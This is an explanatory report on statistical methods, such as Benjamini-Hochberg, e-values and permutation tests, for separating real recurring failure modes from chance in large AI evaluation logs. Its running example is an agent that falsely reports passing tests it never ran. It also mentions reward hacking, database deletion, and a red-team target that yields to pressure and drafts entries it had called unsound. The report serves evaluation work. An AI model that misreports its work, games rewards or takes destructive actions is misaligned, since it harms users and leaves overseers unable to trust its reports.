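# Statistical methods for finding recurring failure modes in large evaluation logs

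## What counts as a recurring failure in an evaluation log

An evaluation of an AI system gives it a series of tasks and scores the results. Many of these systems are now agents, in which a language model calls tools such as a code interpreter or a web browser, reads the results, and continues for anywhere from a few steps to thousands. A transcript is the full record of one run, including its messages, tool calls, tool results and any visible reasoning. An evaluation log is the collection of transcripts, scores and settings from an evaluation. Developers and outside researchers search these logs for recurring harmful or faulty behaviour. They need statistics because a broad search through thousands of transcripts also finds patterns that come from chance, repeated runs of one awkward task, or misreadings.

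Even a modest evaluation produces a lot to read. The example in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) has 400 transcripts, from ten runs of each of 40 computer-security exercises. The failure analysis in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers 6,028 transcripts from 45 benchmarks. That is too many to read closely, so researchers hand most of the reading to a judge, a language model that labels transcripts according to written instructions. (Some tools call it a scanner, a term that also covers keyword searches.) Judges make mistakes, and even people don't always agree on the labels. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, two human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge agreed with the human reference labels at 0.51.

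Red-team transcripts are a special case because a person or a second model, the auditor, tries to provoke misbehaviour in the model under test, the target. In one transcript from *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), the auditor plays a law partner who dismisses the target's objection, and the target then drafts legal entries on grounds it had just called unsound in its own memo. When the auditor announced a harmful purpose at the outset, the targets typically refused. The failure rate in such a log therefore depends on the auditor's tactics as well as on the target.

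### Failure cases and failure modes

A failure case is one transcript in which the unwanted behaviour occurred. A failure mode is a describable kind of failure that occurs at some rate under stated conditions. A proposed failure mode is only a candidate until it has been tested. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference in terms of prediction: a pattern relates inputs to outputs, whereas a set of examples, however striking, does not.

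Describing a kind of failure takes some work because different errors can have the same result. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that computes a total and stops without saving the required report. The report would also be missing if the agent had tried to save it and the write had failed, but that error needs a different fix. They therefore formally define a failure mode as a description, a set of failures that fit it, and a set of similar-looking failures that do not. The definition doesn't specify how often the failure must happen, so a single supporting case can satisfy it.

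A single case is enough for some purposes. If someone has verified that an agent deleted a customer's database, the transcript is a finding and doesn't need a p-value. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives database deletion as an example of a search where a few identified incidents may suffice. Such events are rare enough for a person to check each alarm by hand, so the evaluator's main concern is incidents the search missed. Dubois and colleagues likewise let evaluators act on some flags without formal statistics, such as a flag that reveals a loophole in a task that needs closing.

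"The model tends to delete databases" is a different kind of claim, because it is about how the model usually behaves. One deletion in 2,000 independent transcripts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate between about 1 in 80,000 and 1 in 360. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) distinguish capability, the ability to perform an act, from propensity, the tendency to attempt it, and warn against inferring propensity from anecdotes. They draw a parallel with the ape-language research of the 1970s. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", her trainers recorded it as a feat of composition without asking how often apt pairs of signs would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been cueing the signs. The comparison does not settle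 whether AI systems scheme, and Summerfield and colleagues do not say it does, but it shows why a claim about tendency needs a denominator, such as the number of transcripts examined, and a rival explanation to compare it with. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence for misaligned behaviour, includes a checklist for doing this in practice. It lists several independent generations for each prompt, a report of how much they vary, and control examples that only superficially resemble the behaviour.

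### Null hypothesis, p-value and power

This report uses one invented example throughout. A new model attempts 200 tasks ten times each, producing a log of 2,000 transcripts. A second log holds 2,000 transcripts from an earlier model on the same tasks. A judge reads the new log and proposes 200 candidate failure modes. In one of them, the agent reports that its software tests passed when it never ran them.

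Suppose 31 of the 2,000 new transcripts contain such a false report, and the developer tolerates a rate of 1%. The null hypothesis, the claim being tested, is that the true rate is no higher than 1%. At exactly 1%, a log of this size would contain 20 false reports on average, and some logs would contain more by chance. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis holds. For 31 or more cases, it is about 0.013. This measures how unusual the log would be if the null hypothesis were true, not the probability that the hypothesis is true.

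The figure also depends on treating the 2,000 transcripts as independent, but ten runs of the same task seldom are. If two badly worded tasks accounted for 20 of the 31 cases, 0.013 would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

Power is the probability that a procedure detects an effect that is present. With a cut-off of 0.05, the test in the example needs at least 29 cases. A true rate of 2% would produce that many in about 97% of logs, but a true rate of 1.5%, which is 1.5 times the rate the developer tolerates, would do so in only about 60%. Finding nothing is therefore weak evidence of absence unless the power was high, and power can be very low in small samples. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) simulated an audit with 80 examples for the search and 80 for the check. A real pattern that raised the error rate by ten percentage points passed the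 paper's procedure 3.3% of the time.

### Four meanings of "recurring"

In the test above, a failure is "recurring" if its rate exceeds a tolerated level. Madras and colleagues define a behaviour this way, using a null hypothesis, for example that a model's summaries of famous novels run over 100 words "at most 20% of the time". The tolerated level can be far lower. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. They hypothesised in advance that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur at or above roughly 0.003%, or three conversations in 100,000. A log of 2,000 transcripts is too small to test for a rate that low, because a behaviour at exactly that rate would appear in only about 6% of such logs.

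Often there is no agreed tolerance, so the new log is compared with a reference sample of transcripts that show what is normal, such as those from the earlier model. The null hypothesis is that the failure is no more frequent in the new log than in the reference sample. This test can give the opposite result to a fixed tolerance. If the new model makes 31 false reports and the old one made 30, the new rate is over the limit but almost the same as the old one. With counts of 12 and 2, both rates are under 1%, yet the probability of the new model having 12 or more of the 14 false reports would be only about 0.006 if both models failed equally often and independently from run to run.

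Such a comparison needs matching conditions, because a failure mode has a definite rate only under specified conditions. Williams and colleagues forecast misbehaviour by having a model answer stored user conversations before its release. For one form of reward hacking (collecting reward by an unintended shortcut), they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 but measured 35.2 in real use. They attribute the gap mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

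A failure can also count as recurring if it is concentrated in one slice, which is the set of examples that share a stated property, such as a long input. The null hypothesis is that the property is unrelated to the errors. Repantis and colleagues gave a model 160 questions about linked tables, and it answered 102 correctly. The error rate was 65% on questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% on the rest. To get a p-value for such a difference, they ask what fraction of all possible reassignments of the "long chain" label would produce a gap at least as large. This test doesn't require a tolerated error rate, and the overall rate may be acceptable even when the failure is concentrated in a slice.

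The remaining meaning, which comes from general statistics, concerns a set of transcripts that is abnormal as a group, even if no member stands out. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (Magnani, Sesia and Solari, 2023) tests the null hypothesis that a set of observations contains no outliers, meaning observations from a distribution other than the reference one. Its motivating cases include fraud schemes built from transactions that each look legitimate. In the running example, an analyst might pick 40 tasks in advance and find that the new model's first transcript on each is longer than nine tenths of the reference transcripts. One such transcript would be unremarkable, but 40 out of 40 would be unlikely to happen by chance. The method can also give a lower bound on the number of outliers without identifying any of them. Someone still has to read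 the transcripts before calling the group a failure mode, because a model that had simply become more thorough would also write longer ones.

### What to test, and on which data

A test can check whether each transcript fits the reference sample, or whether each candidate pattern occurs at too high a rate. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) covers the first kind of test and shows that the results for individual observations can't simply be combined into one verdict on the whole set. Their p-values all depend on the same reference sample, so Fisher's test, a standard way of combining p-values, fails.

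The error rate among reported patterns can be much higher than the error rate among flagged transcripts. Suppose a search flags 100 transcripts and 90 of them are real failures. If those 90 belong to three failure modes, and the ten false alarms are grouped into five more with two transcripts each, then five of the eight reported patterns are false.

The other choice is between searching a stored log and sending the model new queries. Searching a stored log costs little and covers the runs that actually took place. Repantis and colleagues, for example, did all their additional analyses without new model calls. However, the number of transcripts is fixed, and analysts are tempted to test a candidate failure on the same transcripts where they found it. New queries provide fresh evidence, but they require continued access to the model and the ability to recreate the original conditions.

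Huang and colleagues take the second route. Once their system has explained a failure, it builds new tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the surroundings. For example, a spreadsheet analysis may become a database query that still ends with saving a file. If there are at least three such tasks and the error recurs in at least two thirds of them, they class it as agent behaviour. If it never recurs, they class it as specific to the original task. This is a sensible guard against reading too much into one odd task, but it is a loose measure of how often the error occurs, because a task counts even if the error appears in only one of several attempts. With three new tasks and three independent attempts at each, an error that occurs in 10% of runs would be classed as agent behaviour about 18% of the time, and one that occurs in 30% of runs about 73% of the time.

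A search of a finished log also cannot find a failure that never occurred in it. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, therefore apply the tolerance to the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure not yet seen. Their method lets a developer keep testing, check an upper bound on that probability as often as desired, and stop once the bound is low enough. The method complements a test of recurrence but cannot replace one, because a kind of failure that has occurred once no longer counts as unseen.

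### Why a wide search misleads

If none of the 200 candidates is real, each test at the 0.05 level still has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the analyst will report an average of 200 × 0.05 = 10 false findings. Reporting only the candidate with the smallest p-value doesn't help, because the smallest p-value among 200 independent tests with nothing to find averages about 0.005. On average, two or three of those tests would give a p-value of 0.013 or less, and 0.013 is the value that looked convincing when false test reports were the only question.

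Even if 20 of the 200 candidates are real and the power is 60%, the analyst finds 12 of them along with 9 false ones (5% of the other 180), so about 43% of the reported failures are false. Measured error rates can be higher. Madras and colleagues ran several searches in which language models proposed and reported behaviours without statistical safeguards, and found that the average share of reported behaviours that were false ranged from 40% to 95%. The usual remedy is to control this average share, called the false discovery rate.

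Any remedy has to count all the candidates, including those that the judge considered and dropped, which is hard when a language model has skimmed 2,000 transcripts and reported what stood out. The count also has to include choices of method. Magnani and colleagues show that an analyst who tries several classifiers and several tests on the same data, and keeps the most appealing result, raises the rate of false alarms in the same way.

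### Four kinds of evidence

An analyst needs evidence that a given method can handle these difficulties. A mathematical proof can guarantee a limit on false findings for every log that meets its assumptions, but it doesn't establish whether a particular log meets them. For example, ten runs of the same task may violate an assumption of independence.

Checks against human labels address a different risk, that the judge or the description is wrong. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), experts read complete transcripts and listed failure types until they found no new ones. A judge then labelled all 800 transcripts, and the researchers compared its labels with human ones. Human annotators accepted 90.0% of the descriptions that Huang and colleagues' system had assigned to failures, and correctly rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong alternatives. Those are good figures for the accuracy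 of the descriptions, but they don't measure how often the failures occur.

In a controlled experiment, the researcher either plants a pattern or shuffles the data to destroy every pattern. The researcher therefore knows which patterns are real and can count false alarms and misses directly. However, planted patterns may be tidier than natural ones.

Audits of real logs examine failures that occurred naturally, but there are no known correct answers to check the findings against. They do reveal problems that no simulation would have included. When Kirgis and colleagues audited an airline customer-service benchmark, they found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks, so some of the apparent recurring agent failures were caused by recurring faults in the benchmark.

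## Rules that limit the share of false findings

A finding is a candidate that the analyst's procedure reports, and it is false if its null hypothesis is true. If a search reports R findings and V of them are false, the false discovery proportion (FDP) is V/R, or zero when R is zero. An analyst can't compute the FDP for a real log because V is unknown. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average FDP over repetitions of the whole procedure. The familywise error rate is the probability of reporting at least one false finding.

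Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed the FDR because the familywise rate is often stricter than the problem requires. One false finding rarely changes the overall conclusion when the list has twenty findings, but it may well do so when the list has two. They also showed that the FDR never exceeds the familywise rate. The two rates are equal if no candidate is real, because any finding then makes the FDP equal to 1. If some candidates are real, the FDR is often much lower.

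The FDR is an average, so controlling it does not guarantee a low FDP in any single log. If no candidate is real, an FDR of 0.10 means that nine logs in ten produce an empty list and one in ten produces a list made up entirely of errors. Benjamini and Hochberg would have preferred to limit the FDP in every case, but no procedure that ever reports anything can do that when all the null hypotheses are true.

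### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

A short list keeps the arithmetic visible. Suppose a judge proposes ten candidates, and tests on fresh transcripts give these p-values:

0.0004, 0.003, 0.009, 0.012, 0.021, 0.04, 0.08, 0.19, 0.42, 0.77

The developer accepts an FDR of 0.10. Without any correction, a cut-off of 0.10 reports seven candidates. The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure, for K candidates and a level α, works as follows:

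1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th p-value with i × α/K, which in this example is 0.01 × i.
3. Find the largest i whose p-value is at or below its limit, and report that candidate and every candidate with a smaller p-value.

The sixth p-value, 0.04, is below its limit of 0.06. The seventh, 0.08, is above its limit of 0.07, and the last three are also above theirs, so BH reports the first six candidates. Because step 3 uses the largest i that passes, BH can report a candidate whose p-value is above its own limit if a later candidate passes.

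At a cut-off t, the analyst expects at most K × t false findings, so K × t divided by the number of findings is a cautious estimate of the false share. BH uses the largest cut-off at which this estimate stays within α. At a cut-off of 0.04 the estimate is 10 × 0.04/6, or 0.067, but at 0.08 it is 0.114, which exceeds α.

The older Bonferroni correction uses a single cut-off of α/K, here 0.01, and reports only three candidates, but it keeps the familywise error rate at or below 0.10. Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated the difference with a 1992 trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients. The researchers claimed lower mortality based on a p-value of 0.0095, from one of 15 comparisons of events after treatment. At a level of 0.05, Bonferroni's cut-off is 0.0033, so the mortality result is not significant. It is significant under BH, where the cut-off for this p-value,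 the fourth smallest, is 0.013.

The gap tends to widen as the number of tests grows. In *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) reanalysed a study of low-level lead exposure in children with 35 outcomes. A familywise method applied to all 35 gave two findings, and BH gave nine. Applying the familywise method separately to each of the study's three groups of outcomes gave six. An evaluator who searches several benchmarks must also decide what counts as one search, and should do so before seeing the p-values.

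### Why it works for independent tests

Wang (2022), in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate*, gives a proof that relies mainly on a cancellation. For a candidate that isn't real, let r be the number of findings BH would report if that candidate's p-value were zero and the other p-values were unchanged. If its actual p-value is at most r × α/K, BH reports the candidate in a list of r findings, and the candidate adds 1/r to the FDP; otherwise it adds nothing.

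When the null hypothesis holds, a p-value falls at or below r × α/K with probability at most r × α/K. Each candidate that isn't real therefore adds at most 1/r × r × α/K = α/K to the FDR, whatever the value of r. Summing over the K₀ such candidates gives an FDR of at most α × K₀/K. With 200 candidates, of which 180 are not real, BH at 0.10 has an FDR of at most 0.09.

The proof uses independence when it holds the other p-values fixed, because doing so must not change the distribution of the p-value being considered. The proof doesn't require continuous p-values. Tests on logs usually start from counts, so only certain p-values are possible, and the null hypothesis often covers a range such as "at most 1%". Benjamini and Yekutieli show that BH's limit still holds in both cases.

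### When the tests depend on one another

Tests on one log are seldom independent. An agent that falsely reports passing tests may also falsely claim to have checked its work, and the two candidates then share many transcripts. (Dependence between the transcripts themselves is a separate problem, and none of the rules in this section solves it.)

Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that BH keeps its guarantee under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a larger p-value for a candidate that isn't real must not make larger p-values elsewhere less likely. Formally, take any set of p-value lists where raising an entry never removes a list from the set. For each true null hypothesis, the probability that the observed list is in the set must not fall as that hypothesis's own p-value rises. The condition does not require this kind of dependence among the real candidates.

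One standard case is comparing several treatments with one control group. Comparing five new models with the same old model on one failure is similar. If the old model happened to fail less often than usual in its log, all five new models look worse.

When a judge must assign each failed transcript exactly one cause, the counts for different causes are negatively dependent, because a transcript counted under one cause can't be counted under another. The correlation is weak for rare failures, about −0.01 for two causes that each occur in 1% of transcripts. Benjamini and Yekutieli report that, for two negatively correlated normal test statistics, a related test exceeds its nominal error rate only very slightly at conventional levels.

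Analysts who don't want to assume anything about how the p-values depend on each other can use the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure (BY), which is BH with α divided by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K. This sum is 2.93 for ten candidates and 5.88 for 200. In the example, the limits shrink from 0.01 × i to about 0.0034 × i, and BY reports four candidates. The fourth p-value, 0.012, is below its limit of 0.0137, but the fifth, 0.021, exceeds its limit of 0.0171.

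The sum comes from the worst case. Suppose the p-value of a candidate that isn't real falls between 0 and α/K. BH may then report it alone, which adds 1 to the FDP. If the p-value falls between α/K and 2α/K, BH can report it only in a list of at least two, so it adds at most 1/2. In the next interval it adds at most 1/3, and so on. Each interval has probability α/K, so the expected contribution is at most α/K times the sum. Under independence, the length of the list can't depend on the p-value in this way. Benjamini and Yekutieli call the distribution that reaches the corresponding bound for a related test "quite bizarre", so BY usually loses power by guarding against a case the analyst won't meet.

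In a small search, Holm's method can give stronger protection than BY without reporting fewer candidates. This stepwise refinement of Bonferroni compares the i-th smallest p-value with α/(K + 1 − i) and stops at the first p-value above its limit. It limits the familywise error rate under any dependence. In the example it also reports four candidates, so BY has no advantage there. With 200 candidates, BY's limits are higher than Holm's from the seventh p-value onward, so BY is worth using when the analyst expects a long list of findings.

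### Estimating how many candidates are real

When many candidates are real, the limit α × K₀/K is well below α. If half of them are real, BH at 0.10 holds the FDR to 0.05, so the analyst could have used a looser rule. Storey (2002), in *A direct approach to false discovery rates*, fixed the cut-off first and then estimated its error rate, the reverse of the usual order. The estimate uses the share of true null hypotheses, K₀/K.

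In the ideal case, the p-values of candidates that aren't real (true null hypotheses) spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of real failures gather near 0. About half of the candidates that aren't real should therefore have p-values above 0.5, and most p-values in that range belong to them. Dividing the number of p-values above 0.5 by half of K, the number of candidates, estimates the share of candidates that aren't real. One of the ten p-values exceeds 0.5, so the estimate is 1/5 = 0.2. A common cautious version adds one to the count and gives 0.4. Running BH at 0.10/0.4 = 0.25 then reports eight candidates, including the one with a p-value of 0.19.

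That is one more than the analyst would have reported with no correction. The formula allows it because it estimates that most of the ten candidates are real, and because a longer list can include more false findings at the same permitted share. But the method needs many more than ten tests, because with so few, a single p-value can change the estimate substantially. If the ninth p-value had been 0.52 instead of 0.42, the estimated share would have been 0.6 and the list would have had seven findings.

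With 200 candidates the estimate is steadier, but using it may not help much. If 180 are not real, about 90 p-values lie above 0.5, so the estimated share of candidates that are not real is 0.9 and the level rises only from 0.10 to 0.11. The gain is often even smaller in tests against a tolerated rate, because candidates that occur far below that rate have p-values close to 1, which pushes the estimated share up, sometimes above 1. Carpentries Incubator's *Direct Approach to FDR and q-values*, a teaching page, recommends Storey's approach for experiments meant to produce a list for later validation, which is also the purpose of a first pass through a log.

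### E-values and the e-BH rule

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis holds. It is like the payout from a bet in which the analyst stakes 1 on the failure being more frequent than the null hypothesis allows. If the null hypothesis is true, she gets back at most 1 on average, so a large e-value, such as 20, would be surprising and is evidence against the null hypothesis.

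Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted BH to e-values. Their e-BH rule sorts the e-values of K candidates from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(k × α), and reports the top k. With ten candidates and α = 0.10, a candidate reported alone needs an e-value of at least 100, while two reported together need at least 50 each and ten need at least 10 each.

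The rule keeps the FDR at or below α × K₀/K under any dependence between the tests, with no correction. If e-BH reports R findings, each has an e-value E of at least K/(α × R), so 1/R is at most α × E/K. Each false finding adds 1/R to the FDP. E averages at most 1 for a candidate that isn't real, so each such candidate adds at most α/K on average. Summing over all K₀ of them gives the bound, whatever the dependence between the tests, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

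To use e-BH on p-values, the analyst needs a calibrator, a function that turns a p-value into a valid e-value. A common family is E = κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With κ = 0.5, E is 0.5 divided by the square root of p. The ten p-values become 25, 9.1, 5.3, 4.6, 3.5, 2.5, 1.8, 1.1, 0.8 and 0.6. The largest is below its limit of 100, the second is below its limit of 50, and no later value meets its limit either, so basic e-BH reports nothing.

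A smaller κ gives larger e-values to tiny p-values and smaller e-values to moderate ones. With κ = 0.1, the first candidate's e-value rises to 114 and e-BH reports it, but a p-value of 0.04 yields 1.8 instead of 2.5. The analyst can also recover some of the loss by what Wang and Ramdas call boosting. In the example, e-BH never uses an e-value below 10, so values below 10 add to the average without contributing to any finding. If the analyst knows how the e-values behave under the null hypothesis, she can multiply them all by a constant until the usable part of the average reaches the allowed limit. For κ = 0.5 and a level of 0.10, their formulas give a factor of 4.5 under any dependence, which yields one finding, and 6.3 under positive dependence, which yields five.

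Much of the remaining loss comes from the calibrator, not from e-BH. Wang shows that BY is a form of e-BH with a step-function calibrator. On the ten p-values, this calibrator gives e-values of 100, 100, 33, 25, 14 and five zeros, so e-BH returns the same four findings as BY. *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025) cites a broader result from 2024 that any procedure that controls the FDR is an instance of e-BH. But the step function is a poor choice if more evidence will arrive later, because it turns a p-value of 0.04 into an e-value of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by later e-values. The square-root calibrator turns the same p-value into 2.5, which the analyst can multiply by the e-value from the next test.

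The following table sets out what each procedure reports on the ten p-values and what it protects against.

| Procedure at level 0.10 | Findings | Error it limits | Dependence between tests it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| BH with Storey's estimate (cautious version) | 8 | FDR | independence |
| No correction | 7 | false alarm in each single test | any |
| BH | 6 | FDR | independence or positive dependence |
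| e-BH, κ = 0.5, boosted for positive dependence | 5 | FDR | positive dependence |
| BY | 4 | FDR | any |
| Holm | 4 | familywise error | any |
| Bonferroni | 3 | familywise error | any |
| e-BH, κ = 0.5, boosted for any dependence | 1 | FDR | any |
| e-BH, κ = 0.5, basic | 0 | FDR | any |

If the p-values are valid and positively dependent, converting them to e-values mostly discards evidence. Wang and Ramdas expect BH to be at least as powerful in that case. Madras and colleagues measured the effect of adding e-BH to searches run by language models. It brought the FDR down to around the target of 0.10 but lost 36% of the true discoveries on average, even with boosting.

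E-values do better when the analyst builds them directly from the data than when she calibrates them from p-values. Suppose that before looking at the 2,000 transcripts, 31 of which contain false test reports, she bets on a rate of 1.5% against the tolerated 1%. Each false report multiplies her stake by 1.5, and each other transcript multiplies it by 0.985/0.99. If the transcripts are independent, she finishes with an e-value of about 13.5, whereas calibrating the p-value of 0.013 with κ = 0.5 gives only 4.4. The result depends on the rate she chooses, and a bet on 2% would have given 4.5.

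e-BH can still limit the FDR when some of its e-values are too high. Wang and Ramdas show that the limit rises in proportion to the error. If slightly wrong assumptions let an e-value average 1.2 instead of 1, a limit of 0.10 becomes at worst 0.12. They know of no similarly simple result for BH. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) requires only that the averages of the e-values for candidates that aren't real add up to no more than K, so one average can exceed 1 if others are low enough.

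### Filtering a controlled list

Developers rarely act on a whole list. They pick the failures that look serious, new or embarrassing, and the FDR guarantee does not cover that smaller set. For example, if one of ten findings is false, the FDP is 1/10. If a developer keeps only three findings, including the false one, the FDP rises to 1/3.

Choosing three findings at random would not change the expected share of false ones. The false finding would be among the three 30% of the time and would then make up one third of them, so the expected share would still be 0.10. The expected share rises if the choice favours false findings. A preference for surprising findings may well do that, because a false finding need not agree with anything else the developer knows about the model.

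Padding a list has a similar effect. Suppose the analyst adds ten failures already known to be real, with p-values close to zero. BH now has 20 candidates, and each known failure raises the limits for the others. The seventh of the original p-values, 0.08, now passes because its limit is 0.085. BH still controls the FDR across the whole list, but the extra finding passes only because the known failures were added. A judge can pad a list unintentionally by describing one real failure in ten different ways.

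Filtering candidates before running the procedure is worse. Suppose the ten candidates had been filtered from 100, and the other 90 had p-values above 0.10. With K = 100, BH's limits are 0.001 × i, and it reports only the first candidate instead of the six it reports with K = 10.

With Bonferroni and Holm, the limit on the familywise error rate still holds if an analyst filters the findings afterward, because if the full list contains no false finding, no part of it does either. BH gives two more findings than Holm in the example, but its limit on the false discovery rate is not guaranteed to hold for a filtered list.

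With e-values, the analyst can freely choose which findings to report and still control the FDR, but a smaller selection needs larger e-values. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) states that the FDR stays within α for any chosen set of S candidates, out of K, whose e-values all exceed K/(S × α). With 200 candidates and α = 0.10, each finding in a list of ten needs an e-value above 200, and each in a list of three needs one above about 667. The equivalent selection with p-values has a weaker guarantee. Wang and Ramdas cite an FDR bound of α × (1 + log(1/α)) for it, under a condition slightly weaker than positive dependence. At α = 0.10 this bound is 0.33, and the analyst would need to use a level of about 0.02 to bring it down to 0.10.

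### Logs that arrive week by week

BH needs all the p-values at once, but a developer who monitors a deployed model gets a new log every week. Running BH separately on each week's log only partly solves this. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that controlling the false discovery rate separately in several families of tests also controls it overall, as long as the families are large and don't consist only of true null hypotheses. Monitoring can easily break the second condition. If the model has no real failures, weekly searches at 0.10 can produce findings in about five weeks of the year, all of them false.

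Online procedures decide on each candidate as it arrives. The earliest well-known one, alpha-investing, gives the analyst an error budget. Each test uses some of the budget, a finding restores part of it, and the analyst stops when none is left. Alpha-investing limits a quantity similar to the FDR, the expected number of false findings divided by the sum of the expected number of findings and a constant. Later rules, such as LORD and SAFFRON, limit the FDR itself when the tests are independent.

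In the simplest of these later rules, the cut-offs used so far must add up to no more than α times the number of findings (or α while there are none). With α at 0.10, the analyst might test the first candidate at 0.05 and halve the cut-off for each later one. A second finding raises the total allowance to 0.20 and a third to 0.30. If there are no findings, the cut-off for the tenth candidate is about 0.0001. A failure that would have easily met the cut-off in the first week can therefore go unreported after a long stretch without findings.

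Online e-BH, which Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2024, softens this by letting the analyst return to earlier candidates. She assigns each candidate a weight in advance, and the weights add up to at most 1. At any time she may report k candidates if each has an e-value of at least 1/(α × k × its weight). Suppose she plans for 500 candidates in a year and gives each a weight of 1/500. With α at 0.10, she can't report a single candidate unless its e-value is at least 5,000, so one that reaches 1,000 in the third week has to wait. If four more candidates reach 1,000 by the twentieth week, she can report all five. Like e-BH, the rule remains valid when the e-values are dependent, which helps here because the same users and tasks appear in many logs.

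The main weakness of online e-BH is its reliance on weights. Madras and colleagues observe that with equal weights over a fixed number of candidates, K, the method reduces to ordinary e-BH with the same K. If the analyst plans for 500 candidates and only 100 appear, every threshold is five times higher than necessary. Unequal weights can cover both short and long searches, but they lose power in each.

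An analyst can also use e-values to accumulate evidence on one candidate. Wang and Ramdas note that the analyst can multiply this week's e-value by last week's if this week's still averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis given last week's result. Averaging the two is always valid. Multiplying two weekly e-values of 2.5 gives 6.25, whereas the analyst would probably have set aside a p-value of 0.04 that missed its cut-off. Section 7 discusses these running products, called e-processes.

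### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

All these rules limit false alarms, but a safety team may reasonably object that missing a real failure is worse. A false alarm wastes some hours of reading, while a missed failure may let a model that deletes data or deceives its users go into service. If missing a failure is 20 times as bad as spending the time to check a candidate, then any candidate with more than a 5% chance of being real deserves a check, and an FDR limit of 0.10 is far too strict.

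Both methods can miss many real effects. In one of Benjamini and Hochberg's simulations, all 32 effects were real, with sizes ranging from weak to strong. On average, Bonferroni detected 42% of them and BH detected 65%.

This is a good argument against using 0.10 for everything, but controlling the FDR doesn't require a particular level. Benjamini and Yekutieli say that the level may be higher than usual when a screening experiment only selects candidates for further research. At 0.25, BH reports eight of the ten candidates in the example. A limit is still useful, because people have to follow up the leads, and Benjamini and Hochberg warned that too many false ones would burden the confirmatory phase. A triage list of 60 candidates at an FDR of 0.30 would contain at most about 18 false leads on average, and a team can decide whether it has the staff to follow those up.

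A public claim that a model tends to sabotage its users' code needs a stricter rule, since a false claim harms the developer and makes the next warning easier to dismiss. Benjamini and Yekutieli recommend familywise control when the current experiment alone has to support a recommendation. The two levels work well in sequence. For example, a team can select eight candidates at 0.25 and then test them on new transcripts with Bonferroni at 0.10. Because the new transcripts played no part in the selection, the team only has to correct for eight tests, which gives a cut-off of 0.10/8 = 0.0125.

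Weights can also account for severity. Before seeing any p-values, the analyst gives each candidate a weight, with the weights adding up to K. She then divides each p-value by its weight and runs BH. In e-BH she multiplies the e-values by the weights instead, and Wang and Ramdas prove that the guarantee then holds under any dependence. Suppose the candidate with a p-value of 0.08 is the deletion of customer data. With a weight of 3 for that candidate and 0.78 for each of the others, BH reports it along with the original six. With a weight of 5, BH still reports it but drops the candidate with a p-value of 0.04. A team that raises the weight only after seeing the 0.08 loses the guarantee.

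The FDR does not measure missed failures, even with weights or a looser level. A procedure that never reports anything has an FDR of zero. Basic e-BH returned an empty list from the same ten p-values in which BH found six failures, and both results are allowed under the FDR limit of 0.10. A developer who reports that a search found no recurring failures should therefore also state the search's power, for example the failure rate it would have detected nine times in ten.

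## Reference samples and what chance alone would produce

The rules in the previous section require valid p-values, and calculating a p-value requires a null distribution, the distribution of results that chance alone would produce. For the 31 false test reports, this came from a standard formula, the binomial distribution, using the tolerated rate of 1%. No formula gives the number of tool calls in a normal transcript, or how odd a normal transcript looks to a judge. The analyst has to estimate these null distributions from transcripts, so her result depends on which transcripts she uses.

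### Choosing the reference

Comparing a new model's logs with an earlier model's logs on the same tasks shows whether the new model has become worse, which developers often want to know before a release. The comparison can't reveal failures that both models share, and it also picks up harmless changes, such as greater thoroughness.

Running the same model on benign prompts shows whether something in the test prompts brings out the behaviour. Suppose the test prompts warn the agent that the developer will replace it if any test fails. If the agent makes 31 false reports with the warning and 5 without it, the warning probably matters. If it makes 31 with the warning and 29 without it, the warning explains little of the behaviour.

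Comparing a transcript with runs that people have read and found clean shows whether it departs from acceptable work. This comparison can expose a failure that the earlier model also has. Because the reference runs contain no failures, they can be used to judge how unusual a transcript is but not to compare failure rates. Reading 999 transcripts at ten minutes each takes about 167 hours. If the reviewers favour short and simple runs, long but acceptable runs in the new log will look abnormal.

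### Shuffling the labels

Suppose the new model makes 31 false reports in 2,000 transcripts and the earlier model makes 18. If the choice of model made no difference, the labels "new" and "old" would be arbitrary. A permutation test therefore pools the 4,000 transcripts, shuffles the labels many times, and counts how many of the 49 false reports are labeled "new" after each shuffle. About 4% of shuffles give 31 or more, so the p-value is about 0.04.

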